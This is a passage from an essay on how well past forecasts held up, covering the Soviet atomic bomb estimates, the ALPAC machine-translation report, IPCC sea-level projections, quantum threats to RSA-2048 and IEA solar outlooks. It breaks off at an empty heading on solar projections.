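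The success rate depends heavily on the $10 billion threshold. Of the 33 technologies for which Funk found usable sales figures, 12 (36%) had sales above $1 billion and four (12%) had sales above $10 billion. The rate also depends on the date at which sales are measured. Natural language processing, a 2001 choice, was still in the range of $1 billion to $5 billion in 2015, but the field later produced today's chatbots. Funk contrasts the magazine's 10% success rate with more than 40% for Kahn and Wiener, but their panel did not require an innovation to earn $10 billion.

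Funk also looked for what the magazine had missed, which few scorers do. Eight technologies absent from its lists had sales above $10 billion in 2015, among them smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. The magazine's only choice related to smartphones in those years was mobile phone viruses. This part of the test is unfair in one respect, because Funk picked the eight after they had succeeded and a list of ten technologies a year must leave most things out. Still, the omissions have a pattern. Funk suspects that the editors relied on university researchers, who tend to think of scientific fields such as synthetic biology before products such as tablet computers.

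Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count missed technologies, which they consider as serious as false predictions. A country that prepares for ten weapons, all of which appear, can still lose to an eleventh that nobody forecast. Hit rates of 70% or 76% do not measure that risk.

### Who wrote the forecasts

None of these studies properly separates institutional consensus forecasts from those of individual specialists. Fye et al. come nearest, finding that forecasts in government documents succeeded about as often as those from other sources, although the wording of the government forecasts needed more interpretation. But this comparison doesn't separate groups from individuals, because a government document may contain one consultant's opinion and a private report may be the work of a large committee.

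Mullins's sample allows a similar rough comparison by publisher. Of the 310 forecasts from governments and international bodies, 113 succeeded (36%), compared with 39 of 121 (32%) from think tanks, research institutes and other organisations. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. All 16 documents came out under an organisation's name, and most used different methods on different subjects. The clearest case of individual authorship is Kahn and Wiener's book, in which 12 of 32 forecasts succeeded, close to the average for the whole sample.

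Kott and Perconti had the best material for comparing forecasters, because a novelist, a think tank analyst and an army project had all described the same year. They declined to compare them, arguing that a novelist writes to entertain and that the analyst, O'Hanlon, had discussed at length uncertainties that their method ignored. That is reasonable, but the published average combines all five sources, so readers cannot compare them either.

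Open Philanthropy lists further obstacles. Past forecasters seldom said how confident they were, there is usually no simple rival forecast to compare theirs with, and many had little reason to care about accuracy because nobody planned to check. Above all, nobody assigned forecasters or methods to questions at random. Trend analysts choose quantities with a measured history, while experts often get questions without one, so the analysts' more accurate dates may partly reflect easier questions. Open Philanthropy also found it hard to learn from the results of the 2018 study it commissioned. It decided to keep recording its own long-range forecasts as probabilities so that it can eventually score them.

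## When would the Soviet Union have the bomb? Estimates of 1945-1949

Between 1945 and 1949, American generals, physicists, journalists and intelligence officers tried to predict how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so historians can compare the predictions with the outcome. The forecasters had an easier task than most because, as Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, they were watching one country and one technology, which their own side had already built. Their estimates still ranged from two years to never, and the news of the test shocked almost everyone.

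### The estimates

Gordin collected most of the individuals' forecasts. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) adds several more, and the CIA's forecasts come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer were physicists. Irving Langmuir was a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, and Harrison Brown had isolated plutonium for the project. Arthur Vandenberg was a senator, and William Laurence was a journalist who had reported on the project from the inside. The Franck committee consisted of seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago.

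| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck committee | 3 or 4 years at most | June 1948 to June 1949 | 2 to 14 months early |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 6 years | October 1951 | 2 years late |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
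| November 1945 | Langmuir | 3 years | November 1948 | 9 months early |
| December 1945 | Vandenberg | perhaps 2 years | December 1947 | 20 months early |
| Early 1946 | Brown | 3 years | early 1949 | about 6 months early |
| April 1946 | Vandenberg | no more than 5 years | by April 1951 | up to 20 months late |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | 5 years | 1951 | about 2 years late |
| October 1946 | CIA | a date range | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
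| December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953 | 1953 or later | at least 3 years late |
| April 1948 | Oppenheimer | not "for a long time to come" | no date | cannot be scored |
| May 1948 | Compton | at least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later | nearly 3 years late at best |
| July 1948 | CIA | earliest mid-1950, most probable mid-1953 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years late |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | a single date | January 1951 | 16 months late |
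| November 1948 | Laurence | about 4 years | November 1952 | 3 years late |
| August 1949 | CIA | unchanged from July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years late |

The CIA issued the last of these forecasts five days before the test. Burr (2009) found that its analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

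### How the CIA's analysts arrived at 1953

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had to combine information from all the US intelligence agencies into a single judgement. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published research, but Soviet security tightened, and by March 1948 CIA field officers reported that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore had to rely on general knowledge of Soviet industry, what they knew of German scientists in Soviet hands and the American experience of building a bomb.

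The analysts based their estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a very small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to reach their first test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, had warned against this kind of comparison because other countries now knew that a bomb would work and could skip many of the experiments.

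Steury also concludes that the American experience did not provide a valid timetable, but the American timetable fits the Soviet dates closely. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, writes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that they later learned the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the test. The match is probably partly luck, because espionage sped up the Soviet project while poor uranium ore slowed it down. But it suggests that the "absolute lower limit" was wrong mainly because the analysts had dated the reactor about five months too late.

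The analysts settled on 1953 instead of 1950 because of a second assumption, about uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the world's known high-grade ore, and since April 1946 the Americans and their allies had restricted exports of equipment that could help a uranium programme. Prewar surveys had found no rich deposits in the Soviet Union. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining poorer but usable ore in the Urals.

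The evidence against this assumption came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant told the Americans that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January the Americans knew that the Soviet order was for 30 tons a month of calcium distilled to a very high purity. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Very pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into the metal that reactors use as fuel, and Lowenhaupt's colleagues found no other industry that needed so much of it at such purity.

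Better evidence came in July 1947, when a source inside the plant supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were making uranium metal. An American laboratory then tested samples and found the calcium pure enough to make uranium for a reactor. The planned supply was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would have used up all the uranium in the analysts' estimate in less than four years.

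The calcium figures and the ore figures could not both be right, and the analysts trusted the ore figures. They inferred from the calcium that the Soviets meant to build two large plutonium reactors, judged that the Soviets had too little uranium for them, and concluded that the programme was going badly. The figures still conflicted in mid-1949. By then, Bitterfeld had distilled enough calcium to produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the analysts thought 850 tons probable from the ore. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris". Steury adds that scientists used to hard data may have distrusted reports from secret sources, although in this case the secret source had supplied shipping records and the hard data were out-of-date geological surveys.

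The calcium evidence showed the scale of the Soviet programme but not its date. Believing it would have removed the analysts' main reason for preferring 1953 to 1950, though it would not have pointed them to August 1949. They did not make that correction even when they revised the ore figures themselves. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director told Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The CIA raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to have by 1955, but still expected the first one in mid-1953.

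More evidence did not help in 1949 either. A joint committee of six agencies produced the July 1949 estimate, and a State Department official wrote in a covering note that reliable intelligence now supported what had been "educated guesses". The new intelligence showed that the Soviets were producing heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. If they relied on heavy water alone, the official wrote, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But the plutonium for the first bomb came from a reactor that used graphite instead, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Lowenhaupt admits that the analysts could also have learned this from the calcium, because the Soviets had demanded a purity that graphite reactors need and heavy-water reactors do not.

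Historians disagree about the underlying cause. Houghton blames the dismantling of the centralised wartime organisation, which had correctly judged that Germany would not get a bomb in time. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, Gallagher and Rovner instead blame the exclusion of outside scientists after the war. The table partly supports them, since Szilard, Bethe, Seitz and Langmuir all came closer than the CIA's estimate of mid-1953. But Compton or Oppenheimer would have given the agency no reason to change its estimate. Inattention may also have contributed, as ORE produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none to the Soviet bomb.

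### Why people with more secrets gave later dates

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect the Soviet bomb later, and that the less informed came closer to the truth. Groves is the clearest example. Unlike most other forecasters, he knew that the Americans and British controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also knew how much industry a bomb required. On 1 June 1945 he heard the heads of American companies that had built the project's plants tell a government committee how long the Soviets would need to copy them. Walter Carpenter of DuPont said at least four or five years for a plutonium plant, even with the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said at least ten years for a uranium separation plant without American knowledge, and three with it.

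These estimates were informed, but they did not address when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not depend on the plant that Rafferty thought would take ten years. The physicists, however, had worked with Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them fully capable of designing a bomb. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that Langmuir had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945 and told Americans that its scientists were excellent and that the country valued science highly.

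Gordin argues that the physicists were wrong about what would take time. The uranium shortage and the ruined economy that Groves worried about did slow the Soviets most, but Groves missed that Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first and could strip factories from Eastern Europe. Groves's October 1945 estimate partly allowed for this, because he said the Soviets would need five to 20 years depending on how "all-out" their effort was. The five-year figure was only about a year too late. His mistake was to move towards the 20-year end of the range the following month.

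Espionage also improved the accuracy of some forecasts that had not accounted for it. Burr writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, the test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951, close to the date that Bethe and Seitz gave. Brown and Langmuir, whose three-year forecasts look accurate, would have been about two or three years early. Groves knew more than anyone about the spying but seems to have ignored it in his estimates, and ORE believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it.

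The link between secrecy and late dates rests on about ten people, and other differences could explain it. Apart from Groves, those who gave late dates did so in 1948, while the early dates were forecast in 1945 and 1946. Politics may also have influenced the forecasts, since many scientists who warned of an early Soviet bomb wanted international control of atomic energy, and an early date strengthened their case. Houghton thinks they lost their influence with the government because of this advocacy.

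The military services had similar incentives. According to Gordin, the new Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected it much later. Both could find evidence for their view. A joint estimate had to satisfy both services, which may help explain why the CIA published two dates three years apart. However, no source shows that the agencies bargained over the dates.

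Gordin compares this secrecy with that of today's AI companies, each of which knows things that outside forecasters don't.

### What "five years" and "having the bomb" meant

Many forecasters said the Soviet Union would have the bomb in five years. Bethe and Seitz said so in 1946, as did Vandenberg. The CIA's estimate of September 1948 gave two dates that fit the figure, mid-1950, about five years after the first American bombs, and mid-1953, about five years ahead. Gordin argues that "five years" gradually came to mean five years from whenever somebody said it. People who had said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. The agreement was reassuring, but the forecasters' reasons differed and sometimes contradicted one another.

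This describes public opinion better than it describes the CIA. The agency's most probable date stayed at mid-1953 from July 1948 until after the test, so the expected wait shrank as time passed. The CIA erred by keeping that date even though its own evidence about uranium had changed.

Gordin also points out that forecasters seldom said what they meant by having the bomb. They could have meant knowing how to build one, running a reactor, producing the fuel, testing a weapon, owning a stockpile or being able to hit an American city. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wrote in 1949 that it might take "quite a few" years before two hostile countries faced each other with large stocks of bombs, a forecast that a single Soviet test did not refute.

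The CIA's first forecast benefits most from a generous reading. In October 1946 it expected the Soviets to bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. According to Burr, the Soviets could have delivered very few bombs at the end of 1951 and did not start manufacturing them in quantity until 1953. The forecast was therefore right if "production" meant manufacture in quantity, but the whole range was too late if it meant a first bomb. The September 1948 estimate removed this ambiguity by forecasting when the Soviets would explode their first test bomb.

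The CIA's forecast gave both an earliest possible date and a most probable date, so its error could be measured from either. In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had missed by only a few months, measuring from the earliest possible date of mid-1950. The chairman read out the most probable date instead, and Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Fay (2014), in *The only completely safe course*, defends the agencies, arguing that estimates are supposed to show possible outcomes and that the range of 1950 to 1953 gave policymakers enough information to plan with.

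That is a fair defence of the October 1946 range, whose earliest date was four months after the actual test. The CIA's later estimates are harder to defend, since they became, as Steury puts it, more precise and less accurate. In December 1947 the CIA called it "almost certain" that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1951. Reading that as a 5% chance of an earlier bomb gives a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible score.

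### Would the median have done better?

After the test, Time quoted the chemist Harold Urey, speaking for American scientists, as saying, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." That October, the Federation of American Scientists' *USSR and the Bomb* observed that nearly everyone, including the federation, had at first taken the test as proof of their own earlier views. The scientists as a group had been less accurate than Urey suggested. Langmuir and Brown were off by less than a year, but the median forecast among the seven scientists in the table who gave their own forecasts was 1951.

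The median of all ten named individuals is also 1951, about two years late. From earliest to latest, using Vandenberg's first guess and Groves's last one from 1945, they are Vandenberg, Langmuir, Brown, Bethe, Seitz, Szilard, Compton, Laurence, Groves and Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer gave no date, but the median depends only on his place in the order, and "a long time" from 1948 surely meant later than 1951. If Groves had stuck to five years instead of moving to 20, the middle two would have been Bethe and Seitz instead of Seitz and Szilard, and the median would still be 1951.

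The median forecast was closer than those of Szilard, Compton, Laurence, Groves and Oppenheimer, about as close as those of Bethe and Seitz, and further off than those of Vandenberg, Langmuir and Brown. An official in 1946 could not have known to listen to those last three. Vandenberg abandoned the two-year guess within six months. With ten people guessing, somebody was likely to come close. The most accurate forecast came from the Franck committee, whose upper limit expired only two months before the test, although by October Szilard, one of its members, was predicting six years.

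The institutions' forecasts differed as much as the individuals' did. The British committee and the CIA made their forecasts in the same month and both relied on the supposed shortage of uranium, but the British date was two and a half years closer to the actual date.

The median also looks better than the CIA's mid-1953 estimate because most of the individuals made their forecasts earlier. Seven of the ten made theirs by 1946, and their median is 1951, near the middle of the range the CIA gave in October 1946. The 1948 forecasts came from Compton, Laurence, Oppenheimer and Groves, who now wrote that the Soviets could not have matched the Americans within a decade even if they had received all the blueprints in 1945. The median of these four was November 1952 at the earliest, not much better than the CIA's. The *New York Times* military editor, Hanson Baldwin, reported in November 1947 that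 officials had come to expect a longer wait than in 1945, and Bush wrote the same in 1949. Individuals and agencies had both moved towards later dates, so averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the error.

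## Forecasts by academy committees: machine translation, sea level and quantum computing

Academy committees work more openly than the agencies that misjudged the Soviet bomb, which worked in secret. They call witnesses, argue over drafts and publish a text that their members can accept. Both committees and individual specialists have made forecasts about machine translation, sea level and quantum computing.

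### Machine translation: the promise and the sceptic

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It used a dictionary of 250 items and six rules (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. He also warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one.

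The rules show how far the demonstration was from that goal. The Russian stem "ugl-" can mean "coal" or "angle", depending on its ending. The dictionary stored both meanings, and a rule made the computer check a code attached to the ending and pick one. No word had more than two possible translations, and the clue was always in a neighbouring word or ending. The designers had also chosen the roughly 60 sentences to suit the rules.

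In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that computers could not translate ordinary text well without human help. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, because a computer would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical".

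He also warned against judging progress by the share of the problem already solved. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, 81 translations (3⁴) remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but choosing the last four words requires knowledge of the world.

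In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which has the "pen" argument as an appendix, Bar-Hillel still expected commercial translation systems that combined a computer with a human editor to appear in the near future.

### What the ALPAC committee concluded

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it, and no member was still active in the field. The committee did question active researchers, including Paul Garvin, who had done the linguistic work for the 1954 demonstration.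 Garvin said he would not advise his company to offer a machine translation service, even one with human editors.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports tests in which scientists read Russian papers translated by computer or by people. Physicists understood 29% less and took 21% longer with unedited computer output than with human translations. In the earth sciences, comprehension was 25% lower. Editing the output made it more readable but removed most of the savings. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited computer translations and $33 for translations by human contractors.

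The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It took machine translation to mean a computer producing useful text with no human editing. It could not rule out a sudden success but thought one "very unlikely".

Pierce wrote in his covering letter that the evidence had "led us all to the same conclusions". But the committee also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who ran the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that unedited output was useless at the time, but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He said that how soon was "anybody's guess". The committee's conclusion does not contradict this, but someone who read only the conclusion would not learn that a leading researcher expected eventual success.

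No crowd forecast from the period is available for comparison. The closest equivalent is the *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1971), which drew on 20 expert consultants from universities and research centres. It was meant to decide whether Bar-Hillel's "fully automatic high quality translation" was a legitimate research goal, not to collect 20 separate predicted dates and take the median.

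### The forecasts after 10, 30 and 60 years

| Forecast | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields within three to five years | 1964: wrong, since the output still needed human editors | 1984: partly right, with systems in use for weather reports and official documents | 2014: right, but about 40 years late |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic translation of human quality in the foreseeable future | 1970: right | 1990: right | 2020: probably still right, by a small margin |
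| ALPAC, 1966: no predictable prospect of useful translation without editors | 1976: mostly right, though large organisations had begun to use machine translation | 1996: right about quality, less clearly about usefulness | 2026: long overtaken |

The verdicts for the early decades rely mainly on *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014). The US Air Force installed the Systran system in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976. Free online services followed in the late 1990s. Google reported in April 2026 that more than a billion people a month used its translation tools to translate about a trillion words.

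Computers took longer to match human quality. Researchers at an annual machine translation contest mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. According to *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Computers have therefore reached Bar-Hillel's standard, an average human translator, in these language pairs. The contest doesn't show that they beat the best translators, because the human translations vary in quality and one ranked 12th of 16 in 2023.

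Bar-Hillel's forecast therefore held for about 60 years, but he was wrong about what programs could ever do. The systems that succeeded learned statistically from very large collections of text instead of following hand-written rules, and Bar-Hillel had criticised researchers for overestimating statistics. Today's language models routinely handle sentences like the one about the pen. ALPAC made a more modest claim, which was less likely to be wrong. But its phrase "predictable prospect" describes what people could foresee in 1966 and gives no date, so no later event could strictly refute it.

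Whether ALPAC was right in the medium term depends on what counts as "useful" translation. According to Hutchins, the crude output of the early systems satisfied many readers who mainly wanted information quickly. The committee itself calculated that human translation was cheaper for a document with more than 20 readers, which implies that unedited computer output was cheaper for one with only a few. It treated a 29% loss of comprehension as failure, but a reader who would otherwise have had no translation could have found that loss well worth accepting.

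### What ALPAC did to research

ALPAC counted about $20 million in spending by the agencies over ten years. Hutchins thinks only $12 million to $13 million of it went to machine translation research in the United States, because the total included computer equipment and other projects. The committee wanted the money to go to tools for human translators, such as automatic glossaries, and to using computers to study language. According to a letter printed with the report, Pierce was asked to state the needs of this second field separately because of fears that sponsors would cut it too. He put them at $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

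Large-scale US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins considers the committee's effect real but easy to exaggerate. Projects at three American universities had already ended by 1964, while two others continued into the 1970s. Researchers in Canada, France and Germany carried on, and the Canadians had a working system for translating weather reports by 1976.

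ALPAC's forecast led to funding cuts that may have helped make it true, so its accuracy in the 1970s is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. But researchers in other countries kept working and also failed to produce human-quality translations for decades, so the committee was probably right about how hard the problem was. Successful methods also needed far more computing power and translated text than anyone had in 1966.

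The committee saved its sponsors from paying for a product that was far from ready. It also delayed American work on cheaper and cruder uses, mainly because it had considered only the government's need to read Russian science. Hutchins faults it for overlooking international commerce, which created much of the later demand. A better forecast of the technology would not have corrected that omission.

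### Sea level: what the IPCC left out in 2007

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which supporters of the UN's AI panel often took as their model, issues reports that hundreds of scientists write and governments approve. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. Most of the projected rise came from melting glaciers and the expansion of water as it warms, both of which scientists could calculate reasonably well. They had more trouble predicting how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would slide into the ocean. New observations had shown parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the computer models predicted.

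*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), describes four ways the IPCC's authors could have handled ice flow in their sea level forecast. They could have used the existing models and warned about their flaws. They could have published several rough estimates, but the research behind these was new and had not yet passed peer review. They could have called their range a probable lower limit. They chose the fourth option, which was to assume that the ice would keep flowing at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003.

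That assumption added only about 3.5 centimetres over 110 years, because the full IPCC report (2007) put the recent acceleration of the ice at 0.32 millimetres a year. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* warned that the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher, or as much as 0.79 metres instead of 0.59, if the ice flow grew in line with global temperature. The IPCC added that it could not exclude larger values and understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* reprints that statement beside a chart of the figures.

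A careful reader would have known that 0.59 metres was not the worst case, but an engineer who took only the headline range would have missed this. Individual scientists soon published higher figures, some as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had.

In 2019 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and colleagues filled the gap with estimates from a crowd of 22 ice-sheet experts, whom they questioned separately and weighted with Roger Cooke's method. Under high emissions, the group's 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 extended beyond two metres. Experts can give a probability for a process that they cannot yet model, but a panel that relies on published calculations has to leave it out or describe it in words. We expected this difference from the theory of group forecasts, because committees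 tend to drop the extremes when they agree on a range.

### Do climate panels lean towards caution?

Brysse and colleagues argue that the omission was part of a pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one. They also face worse consequences for a false alarm than for an underestimate. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Unexpectedly warm weather prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. A NASA spokesman promised that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

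Committees may strengthen this tendency, because members who disagree can settle on the less surprising figure. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each had given too little emphasis to the extreme possibilities. These are recollections from interviews, and comparing private estimates with published ones would be a much better test.

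Comparing the forecasts with later measurements gives stronger evidence. In 2001 the IPCC expected the sea to rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. However, Brysse and colleagues relied on a few reviews that used much of the same data, so several of their confirmations should be counted as one.

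The IPCC's first report, in 1990, is the main counterexample. It predicted about 0.3 °C of warming per decade if emissions continued as usual, and the world warmed by about 0.19 °C per decade over the following years. Sea level also rose less than the report's middle estimate. Part of the error came from the emissions scenario rather than the climate science, because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC had assumed.

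The 1996 report did much better on sea level. It projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and satellites measured 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025). But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other causes by about 1 centimetre, which partly offset the error. This result counts against a general bias towards low totals but supports the narrower claim that panels underestimate ice-sheet melt.

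Hurricane forecasts are another exception to the pattern that the need for agreement makes larger groups more cautious. In 2007 the IPCC expected the most intense storms to become more common. Three years later a separate and much smaller group, made up of ten experts with a wide range of opinions, made a somewhat weaker claim.

It is too early to judge the 2007 range. Sea level has recently been rising by about 3.8 millimetres a year. At that rate, it would rise about 27 centimetres more by the mid-2090s, on top of the roughly 9 already measured, for a total near the middle of the range. But the rate has doubled in 30 years, so the total will probably be higher.

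To reach consensus, the IPCC limited its 2007 forecast to processes that scientists could calculate, and it has since changed how it presents the rest. A more recent chart, *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*, uses a separate dashed line to show what could happen with unlikely ice-sheet processes that scientists cannot rule out. The likely range is still an agreed judgement, but the chart also shows planners what that range excludes.

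### Quantum computing and RSA-2048

Much of the world's encrypted traffic has relied on RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number (617 digits in RSA-2048) into its two primes. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which often have errors. A useful code-breaking machine would need a great many of them because engineers must combine many physical qubits into each reliable one.

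The US National Academies, successors to the body that appointed ALPAC, published *Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects* in 2019, after releasing a draft in December 2018. Their committee judged it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine that could break RSA-2048 within a decade, given the state of the field and its recent rate of progress. Unlike ALPAC's forecast, this one has a defined event and a deadline, but it has no probability, so one reader could take "highly unexpected" to mean 1% and another 10%.

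The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation, has surveyed quantum specialists every year since 2019. For each of several time horizons, the specialists choose a range for the probability that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours will exist. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, who run the survey, average the lower and upper ends of those ranges separately. In 2024, the averages from 32 specialists were 19% and 34% for the next ten years.

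The survey's forecast looks far less reassuring than the committee's, but a specialist could agree with both because they cover different decades. The committee's runs to about the end of 2028 and the survey's to 2034. The survey's panel also changes from year to year, so a rise in the average may partly reflect who answered.

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million noisy qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assumed the same error rate, so the reduction came from better algorithms, better error correction and a longer running time.

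These figures are not forecasts, because they carry no date, but they change the forecasts of anyone who extrapolates from hardware. If the number of usable qubits doubles every *T* years, cutting the requirement by a factor of *f* brings the date forward by

*T* × log₂ *f*

years. For a factor of 20, log₂ *f* is about 4.3. The date moves forward by about four years if qubits double every year, and by nearly nine if they double every two years. This assumes that the number of qubits is the main obstacle, whereas engineers also have to keep them accurate and working together for days. Gidney's slower machine might also fail the survey's 24-hour test, although a spy with a valuable message to read would hardly mind waiting a week.

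By December 2026 nobody had publicly broken RSA-2048 with a quantum computer, and the decade covered by the committee's forecast had about two years left. If the forecast holds, this one question will provide little evidence about whether the committee judged the risk better than the specialists, because everyone who gave a low probability for that period will score well.

The committee's advice mattered more than its date. It urged governments to develop and adopt encryption that quantum computers cannot break, even if the machine was more than a decade away. Mosca's rule for this decision compares three periods: *x*, the time for which data must stay secret; *y*, the time it takes to replace the encryption; and *z*, the time until the machine exists. Data are at risk if

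*x* + *y* > *z*,

because an enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them later. If a hospital must keep records private for ten years and needs eight to change its systems, it should already be changing them if the machine could arrive within 18 years. A committee that ruled out only the next ten had given the hospital no reason to wait. The US standards agency NIST, which had begun looking for replacements in 2016, published its first standards in August 2024. Consensus therefore did not delay preparation here, since the committee had tied its advice to the damage that an early machine would do and not to the date it thought most likely.

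## Official energy outlooks and the growth of solar power

Academy committees usually answer a question once, but the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, revisits the same question every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Readers can therefore compare editions to see whether the agency learned from its errors. For about twenty years, it expected the growth of solar power to stop almost immediately, but the growth continued.

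### How the agency makes an outlook

The projections come from a computer model of energy supply and demand. IEA staff enter assumptions about costs, demand and government policy, and the model calculates which power plants get built in each region. Almost 200 outside reviewers commented on the 2016 edition. According to Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* (2016), the agency published neither their comments nor its replies, whereas the IPCC's open review drew 140,000 comments.

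Each edition contains several scenarios. The central one was called the New Policies Scenario until the agency renamed it the Stated Policies Scenario (Evans, 2019, *'Profound shifts' underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*). This scenario shows roughly what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already set out and renewed them when they expired. In the Current Policies Scenario, expiring policies lapse. Other scenarios start from a climate target and work back to the energy system that would meet it.

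The scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* are not formally forecasts. De Vos and de Jager (2014), in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables*, which draws on a review by an IEA sub-programme, describe the outlook as a sketch of possible pathways. They also warn that presenting one scenario as the reference inevitably affects governments that plan around it. In *World Energy Outlook 2024*, the central scenario gives "a sense of the energy sector's direction of travel", which is hard to distinguish from a loose forecast. The IEA also publishes a yearly renewable energy report with figures for about the next five years, which it does call forecasts.

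### Solar projections and what happened

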